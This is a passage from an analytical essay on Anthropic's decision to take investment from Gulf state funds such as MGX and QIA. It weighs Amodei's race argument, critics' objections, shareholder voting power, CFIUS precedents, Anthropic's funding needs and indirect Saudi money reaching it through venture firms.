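Whatever the lead is worth, Lab A prefers a ban (0) to both labs taking the money (−4). If there is no ban and Lab B takes the money, Lab A does better by taking it too (−4 rather than −5). Lab A can therefore campaign sincerely for the ban and still take the money if the campaign fails, so Amodei's argument is valid in this case.

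But if a lead is worth 3 points, Lab A would take the money even if Lab B refused. Lab A could still sincerely want a ban, but it could not honestly say that it was taking the money only because Lab B had. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Jack Clark also saw in OpenAI's "countries plan".

If a lead is worth only 1 point, Lab A prefers to refuse the money as long as Lab B does. But suppose Lab A takes it because it assumes Lab B is about to. Lab B was prepared to refuse, but it now faces −5 if it holds out and −4 if it follows, so it follows. Both labs end up at −4 when they could have had 0, and each can say that the other left it no choice. In this case the argument is an excuse, and acting on it helps cause the race that both labs say they regret.

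Amodei was responding to a race that his rivals had already started. MGX already held stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI had announced Stargate UAE two months before the memo. But Anthropic could still have made the race worse, because real companies return to investors repeatedly, which the example leaves out. When Anthropic started to compete for Gulf capital, OpenAI gained a reason to offer the funds something that Anthropic would not, such as a data center.

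The example also shows that a choice can be consistent without being good for anyone else. When Lab A follows Lab B, it improves its own score by 1 point and worsens Lab B's by more. The table leaves out the harm to people outside the two companies. Anthropic's argument therefore also depends on the premise that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier than with only its competitors there.

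Amodei's later writing makes this premise more important. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that a company that declined to build powerful AI would barely delay it, because its rivals would get there almost as quickly. If so, refusing Gulf money would not slow AI much, and Anthropic's presence at the frontier has little effect on when powerful AI arrives. The benefit of its presence has to come from what it does differently, such as making its models safer or persuading governments to regulate. Someone who doubts that Anthropic behaves much better than its rivals should find the memo unconvincing, even if its logic is sound.

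### The rule Anthropic wanted was about data centers

Amodei defends doing something that one had tried to ban. Anthropic had supported restrictions on advanced chips and opposed big data centers in the Middle East, but that campaign had largely failed by the time OpenAI announced its Abu Dhabi site in May 2025. Anthropic then decided to sell shares rather than build a data center in the region.

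This helps Anthropic against the charge of hypocrisy. It had opposed Gulf data centers and still did, so it had not adopted the practice it had condemned. It was more like a company that campaigns against advertising to children, loses, and then advertises more to adults to try to keep up with its competitors.

The difference also weakens the appeal to a failed ban. Anthropic's failure to stop the race over data centers does not make it acceptable to sell shares to autocratic governments, so that decision needs its own defense. The memo defends it by distinguishing financial returns from control. But Anthropic is not known to have sought a common rule on shares before deciding that it had to compete for Gulf investors. It could have asked the other labs to agree to limits on state ownership, or asked Congress to let CFIUS review large passive stakes held by foreign governments. Those efforts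 might well have failed too, especially since OpenAI and xAI already had Gulf investors, but Amodei could then have said that Anthropic had also tried to stop a race over investment.

### Reactions in July and August 2025

No Anthropic employee appears to have objected publicly to the decision. This is weak evidence about what staff thought, since they could argue about it on Slack, and employees of a private company have good reasons not to criticise its fundraising in the press.

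Journalists mostly treated the memo as a reversal. CNBC compared it with Amodei's earlier warnings about giving authoritarian governments soft power, and The Decoder contrasted it with his 2024 writing about democracies. Futurism was the most hostile, calling the optics "horrific" and citing the UAE's record of detaining prisoners of conscience and torturing immigrant workers. It also said Amodei was right to expect a public relations problem.

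Amodei's distinction between money and control partly answers The Decoder, because a shareholder without votes does not set the terms on which AI is introduced. It does not address Futurism's objection, which is about whom Anthropic should do business with. On that question, Amodei had said only that the downside was real but worth accepting.

Evans did not condemn the decision. He saw a race for capital in which Amodei could not let Anthropic fall behind if others were willing to take the money. This is probably the simplest explanation of the memo, but it should worry people who want Anthropic to keep refusing data centers in the Gulf. If Anthropic must accept whatever its rivals accept to keep up, the same reasoning could one day justify a data center in Abu Dhabi. Amodei's position requires Anthropic to refuse some things even when refusing puts it behind.

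Some AI safety writers had already rejected the strategy behind the memo. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argued that democracies should not race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He argued that nobody knows how to control such a system, so even whoever builds it first may lose control of it. If he is right, it matters little whether Anthropic's money comes from Qatar or California, because the harm comes from using it to build such systems faster.

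Amodei replies in his January 2026 essay that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI even if every company in the democracies stopped. He favours denying them chips for a few years to give democracies more time to build AI carefully. The two men disagree about whether countries could enforce a general slowdown and how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, and the source of Anthropic's capital does not settle either question.

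### What Anthropic has explained since

The memo soon led to Gulf investment. Within a week, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was in talks with Middle Eastern investors at a valuation of around $150 billion. QIA invested in September, and MGX followed in 2026. GuruFocus' *Qatar Just Crashed the AI Party* described QIA's investment as "not just a passive check", but its evidence was that Anthropic had named the fund as a significant investor, and a significant investor does not necessarily have voting rights or access to technology.

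Anthropic has not publicly explained why the UAE and Qatar are acceptable investors. Amodei came closest in his January 2026 essay, when he discussed undemocratic countries with large data centers. He considered them less dangerous than the Chinese Communist Party because most have no companies that build frontier models, and most are less repressive. His main worry was that their governments could seize the data centers and use the AI inside them. A fund that only owns shares poses no such danger, so the passage is consistent with the memo. But Amodei did not mention any Gulf state or discuss shareholders, and his reasoning would apply to Saudi Arabia as much as to Qatar.

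In a footnote to the same essay, he opposed Gulf-style data centers less firmly than he had in the memo. He acknowledged arguments for building them in countries with various kinds of government, especially if companies from democracies control them. He thought they posed little risk unless they were very large, and advised caution about building those where the rule of law is weak. This brings him somewhat closer to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in May 2025 that the American chip deal with the UAE and Saudi Arabia could be anything from reasonable to "civilizational suicide", depending on its security terms (Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*).

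Anthropic's broader position on authoritarian governments has not softened. Its *2028 AI leadership*, a May 2026 paper on competition with China, says that "democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes" should be responsible for the rules of AI. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and gradually admit countries less naturally aligned with them. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression. He did not argue that investment could draw the Gulf monarchies towards such a coalition, and Anthropic is not known to have asked its Gulf investors' governments for any commitment against such repression.

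Anthropic has also not announced a change in its position on Saudi money. WIRED named only the UAE and Qatar as countries Anthropic would approach, and no Saudi state fund is known to have joined any of its funding rounds. Anthropic may therefore have excluded Saudi money for as long as it could choose its investors. Since its shares began trading in November 2026, PIF has been able to buy them on the stock market without asking Anthropic.

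## The case for refusing, and the evidence on influence and need

The main objection to taking Gulf money is that owning shares in the labs would enrich repressive rulers and give them a claim on a technology that their security services could misuse. Critics also doubt that a lab can credibly warn about authoritarian AI while an authoritarian government owns part of the lab.

### The Intercept's criticism of Anthropic

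The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* made the fullest version of this case in June 2026, in response to Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper on China. That paper describes two possible worlds in 2028, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* summarises them. In one, the United States has a commanding lead in AI. In the other, Chinese labs have kept pace and authoritarian governments set the rules. Anthropic warned that in this second world, which American computing power would have helped bring about, the best models would "enable automated repression at scale".

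The Intercept objected that the paper does not mention Anthropic's own authoritarian shareholder. The UAE bans political parties and a free press, and its political dissidents face torture. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives the country 18 out of 100. The State Department's human rights report for 2024 cites credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and repression of people living abroad.

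The objection is more specific in the case of MGX, an Anthropic shareholder, because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, has a record of the AI surveillance that Anthropic's paper warns about. In a 2020 investigation, Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, put Tahnoon at the center of Emirati hacking and surveillance operations. Marczak also tied him and G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the New York Times had exposed as a government spying tool. A former G42 engineer told WIRED that AI analysed every ToTok call and message for anything the government considered suspicious.

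Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the Abu Dhabi stake suggested Anthropic's stance was "a cynical policy position" rather than a sincere attachment to democracy. He thinks the labs talk about national security to discourage regulation. ChinAI criticises the same paper for almost the opposite fault, unquestioning faith in the beliefs it expresses. Neither criticism shows that the paper is wrong about chips, and Tokson broadly supports restricting exports to China.

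Anthropic could reply that the UAE has no frontier lab to rival America's and is not a military competitor of the United States. Anthropic and G42 declined to comment to The Intercept, and MGX did not respond. Anthropic's silence weakens its case with governments, because it is asking them to treat authoritarian AI as an emergency and some of them will want to know why Abu Dhabi is an exception.

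The Intercept also found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude. The records do not show what the staff do with it. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude for censorship or disinformation, but G42 could remain a customer even if MGX sold all its shares.

Human rights groups have made a related case against Saudi Arabia's fund. In a 2024 report, Human Rights Watch argued that PIF had helped carry out abuses and benefited from them. One of the fund's companies owned the two planes that carried Khashoggi's killers to Istanbul. Critics in Congress and former lab staff have focused more on chips and data centers than on shares. Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department in January 2024 to consider export restrictions on G42. Later that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI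 researcher, argued against building the most important AI clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships.

### What would refusing achieve?

If a lab refused, the rulers would lose little. MGX's paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic is enormous for one investment, but Abu Dhabi's state funds manage well over $1.5 trillion. The gain adds a little over 1% to that and probably doesn't change what the government can afford to do to dissidents.

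Many people would still refuse, for the same reason they would not sell a house to a gangster who could easily buy the one next door. They think it is wrong to profit from such a partnership, whatever the effect on the partner.

Endeavor, the Hollywood talent company, returned a $400 million investment to PIF in 2019 after Khashoggi's murder. A lab could also refuse such money, but it would need to decide which governments to exclude. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round, and Freedom House rates Singapore only "partly free". A rule against governments that jail or kill their critics would be easier to defend than one against every state that is not a full democracy. This narrower rule would probably exclude the UAE as well as Saudi Arabia.

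### Does a passive stake bring influence?

The Gulf funds have very little formal power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides its main shares into Class A, with one vote each, and Class N, which has the same claim on profits but generally no vote and is held mainly by strategic business partners such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic sold Class A shares to the public, so any that MGX bought in the offering carry votes. MGX's stake therefore includes some voting shares, unlike the Mubadala affiliate's 2024 purchase, which was entirely non-voting.

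A small stake in Anthropic carries little voting power. Amazon and Google own 28% of the company in non-voting shares, so Class A shares make up at most about 72%. If MGX held 1% of Anthropic, all in Class A, it would have about 1.4% of the Class A votes. The founders' special share has more votes than all the Class A shares combined, which leaves MGX with roughly 0.7% of the general vote. That vote fills only three of the seven board seats. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and, together with employees, can overrule even the trust that elects the other four directors.

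No Gulf fund is known to have a seat on Anthropic's board or access to its technology. Large investors in private companies often negotiate for regular financial information, and Anthropic has not disclosed whether MGX or QIA did.

Amazon and Google show how a shareholder can have leverage over a company without votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through the big cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that these relationships create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Zinner notes that the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, though this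 does not show that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure.

On this measure, Gulf funds have much less leverage over Anthropic than its American investors do, because Anthropic does not depend on the funds for chips or customers. They have more leverage over OpenAI, which has a data center in Abu Dhabi and sells to the government there. The case for refusal is also somewhat weaker because replacing Gulf money with more from Amazon and Google would have made Anthropic more dependent on two companies that sell rival models.

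Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 showed how shareholders behave when a lab's principles threaten their investment. The company insisted on limits to the military's use of Claude, and the government responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met the defense secretary and declined to take Anthropic's side. The investment firms Lightspeed and ICONIQ contacted other shareholders to look for a solution. Some investors openly criticised Anthropic's position, while others admired it.

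Anthropic had not given up its limits when Mathews wrote. The episode therefore supports the conclusions that investors lobby and that a lab with founders in control can resist them. Mathews names no Gulf fund among the investors who intervened.

#### Has Anthropic gone quiet about the Gulf?

If Gulf investors had influenced Anthropic, the most likely sign would be a weakening of Anthropic's opposition to data centers in their countries. The evidence of this is thin. In December 2025, three months after QIA invested, Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's work on national security policy, stressed access to advanced chips and told the Senate that current decisions would determine whether powerful AI systems "are built in democracies with rule of law or in authoritarian states". A month later, in the footnote, Amodei opposed Gulf-style data centers less firmly than before. The May 2026 paper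 concentrated on China.

Anthropic still supports limiting authoritarian regimes' ability to develop and deploy AI, but its public statements since September 2025 have largely not singled out the Gulf. The money could explain this, but so could the Trump administration's earlier approval of the Gulf chip deals, which left Anthropic less to gain by opposing them. Outsiders can't tell from the statements alone whether the money made a difference. A better test would be a new decision that mattered to Gulf governments and required Anthropic to take a side, such as an export licence for a much larger cluster.

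#### Uber and the Saudi board seat

The best-known example of a technology executive softening his words about a Gulf shareholder is Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. PIF invested $3.5 billion in Uber in 2016, and the fund's governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan, joined Uber's board. In an Axios interview in November 2019, Khosrowshahi called Khashoggi's murder a "serious mistake" by the Saudi government. He compared it with the crash in which an Uber self-driving car had killed a pedestrian, and suggested that people who make mistakes can be forgiven. After the interview he told Axios he regretted his remarks, and said that the murder was reprehensible and that nobody should forget or excuse it.

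It is hard to imagine Khosrowshahi making that comparison about a government with no stake in Uber. But al-Rumayyan was already on the board in October 2018, and his seat did not stop Khosrowshahi from withdrawing from a Saudi investment conference because of Khashoggi's disappearance. The whole industry was offending the Saudi government at the time, though.

A director has far more influence than a passive shareholder. He sees confidential plans, meets the chief executive regularly and votes on whether to keep him. MGX and QIA have none of this at Anthropic. But like al-Rumayyan, they can offer the prospect of investing again, which is the soft power that Amodei acknowledged in his memo.

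### Does a stake create a security risk?

CFIUS considers whether a foreign buyer might want to do harm, whether the American business has a weakness that the buyer could exploit, and how serious the damage would be. Access to technical information can bring even a small stake under review, but financial results do not count as technical information, so a fund can study a lab's accounts and still be treated as a passive investor.

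The clearest Gulf precedent in AI is Rain AI, a California startup that was designing chips modelled on the brain. Prosperity7, Saudi Aramco's venture capital fund, led a $25 million investment in it in 2022. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that CFIUS had made Prosperity7 sell its shares, which went to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley firm. Altman had invested about $1 million of his own money in Rain. OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to buy $51 million of its chips, according to WIRED.

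The Rain case shows that the US government will force out a Gulf investor after a deal has closed, even when the sum is tiny by the standards of frontier labs. It is weaker evidence about MGX, because CFIUS does not publish its reasons, Prosperity7 was the lead investor in a young company, and Rain's value lay entirely in its chip designs. The political climate has also changed. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a faster review process for investors from allied and partner countries, provided they keep their distance from America's adversaries.

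A truly passive stake does not give its owner model weights or the means to steal them. The more realistic danger is that a friendly shareholder becomes a large customer, then asks for a version of the model that runs on its own computers. Each of these steps would need a separate decision by the lab, and some would need government approval. There is also a modest security argument for letting the investor hold shares, because they are under American jurisdiction and Washington could freeze them if the investor's government turned hostile.

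### Did Anthropic need the money?

Shortly before Anthropic's February 2026 round closed, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to invest "hundreds of millions of dollars". The round raised $30 billion, so an investment of $300 million would have been 1% of the total, and $900 million would have been 3%.

Anthropic could easily have managed without MGX's money. Bloomberg had expected the round to raise more than $20 billion, and the final total was up to $10 billion higher. Without MGX, Anthropic would still have raised far more than $20 billion.

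But the final amount is private, and MGX's later profit suggests that the estimate leaves out something important. Varghese reports that MGX already held Anthropic shares before that round. The table shows how much MGX would have had to spend to make $20 billion from any single purchase. The figures for the two private rounds don't account for later share sales, so the real amounts would be higher.

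| Purchase | Value of $1 invested, at the November 19 close | Spending needed for a $20 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| FTX's shares, 2024 | About $60 | About $340 million |
| February 2026 round | At most $4.60 | At least $5.6 billion |
| May 2026 round | At most $1.81 | At least $24.6 billion |
| Stock market listing | $1.17 | About $117 billion |

The figure for FTX's shares comes from Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer who bought some of them in 2024. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* reports that he paid $50 million and now values his stake at $3 billion.

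An investment of $900 million in February 2026 could have earned MGX at most about $3.2 billion. The other $17 billion or so of profit must have come from an older, cheaper stake or from much larger purchases in 2026. Mubadala helped to found MGX, so MGX may have taken over some of the shares that Mubadala's affiliate bought from FTX. If so, most of the profit came from an investment that was paid to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic. If MGX instead made much larger purchases in 2026, the estimate of 1% to 3% is too low. At the extreme, MGX would have invested $5.6 billion in the February round, nearly a fifth of the total.

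The UAE's stake in Anthropic now looks larger than The Intercept assumed in June, when it took the stake to be relatively small because MGX had bought late. *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report from 界面, concludes that MGX's $20 billion paper gain would make it one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic partners.

MGX's share of a round also understates its value in other ways. A co-lead investor can reassure others, and an extra bidder can push up the price, so founders and existing shareholders give up less of the company. The estimate also leaves out QIA's contributions. When Amodei wrote his memo in July 2025, Anthropic's latest round had raised only $3.5 billion, and he could not have known that investors would offer twenty times as much within a year.

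By late 2026, Anthropic's need for Gulf money had largely disappeared. By Lichtenberg's count, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion before the listing. In the listing, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including the underwriters' extra allotment (Anthropic 2026). Zinner estimates that the company will keep about $117 billion from the listing and its private share sale. Together with the $131 billion it already held, this is about three and a half times the contractual payments due in the year after September 2026. Its commitments beyond that year are much larger, but Anthropic can now try to meet them by selling shares to anyone.

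OpenAI would find refusal harder, since it has struggled to fill its autumn round and UAE funds might supply half of its reduced target.

### Can a refusal be complete?

A lab that declines to sell shares directly to a Gulf fund may still receive Gulf money through other investors. Venture capital firms get most of their money from outside backers, known as limited partners, and seldom name them. In 2023, however, Sanabil, a Saudi investment company owned by PIF, published a list of the firms it had backed. *Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia are still closely intertwined despite age-old controversy* (Mathews, 2023) reproduced the list, which included Coatue, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and ICONIQ.

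All four later helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026. Darasha lists Dragoneer and Greenoaks among the round's four lead investors, and Coatue and ICONIQ among its six co-leads. This does not show that Saudi money was in the round, because each firm can run several funds with different backers, and Sanabil may have invested only in funds that never bought Anthropic shares.

The sums could still be significant. Coatue's stake in Anthropic was worth $10.5 billion around the time of the listing, according to Hedgeweek's *Coatue poised for multibillion-dollar gain from $10.5bn Anthropic stake*. If a Saudi investor had supplied 1% of the money behind that stake, the investor's indirect holding would have been worth about $105 million.

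Finding out would be difficult for an outsider. Mathews contacted 36 of the firms on Sanabil's list, and none would discuss the relationship with her. The cofounder of another, Village Global, told The Information that confidentiality agreements prevented him from discussing its backers. A lab has more bargaining power than a journalist, at least while investors are competing to invest in it. It could require each firm to certify that no money from certain governments would go into the lab's shares, although some firms might refuse or have to set up a separate fund.

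Limited partners rarely learn a company's technical secrets or deal with its executives. CFIUS's rules reflect this, generally exempting foreign investors in American-run funds who have no control over the fund's decisions and no access to technical information. A lab that unknowingly accepted a foreign government's money through such a fund would still enrich that government, but would have little reason to fear offending it.

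The same is true of shares that a Gulf fund buys on the stock market, since the money goes to the seller and Anthropic owes the buyer no favours. OpenAI remains private and can still decide which governments to ask for money.
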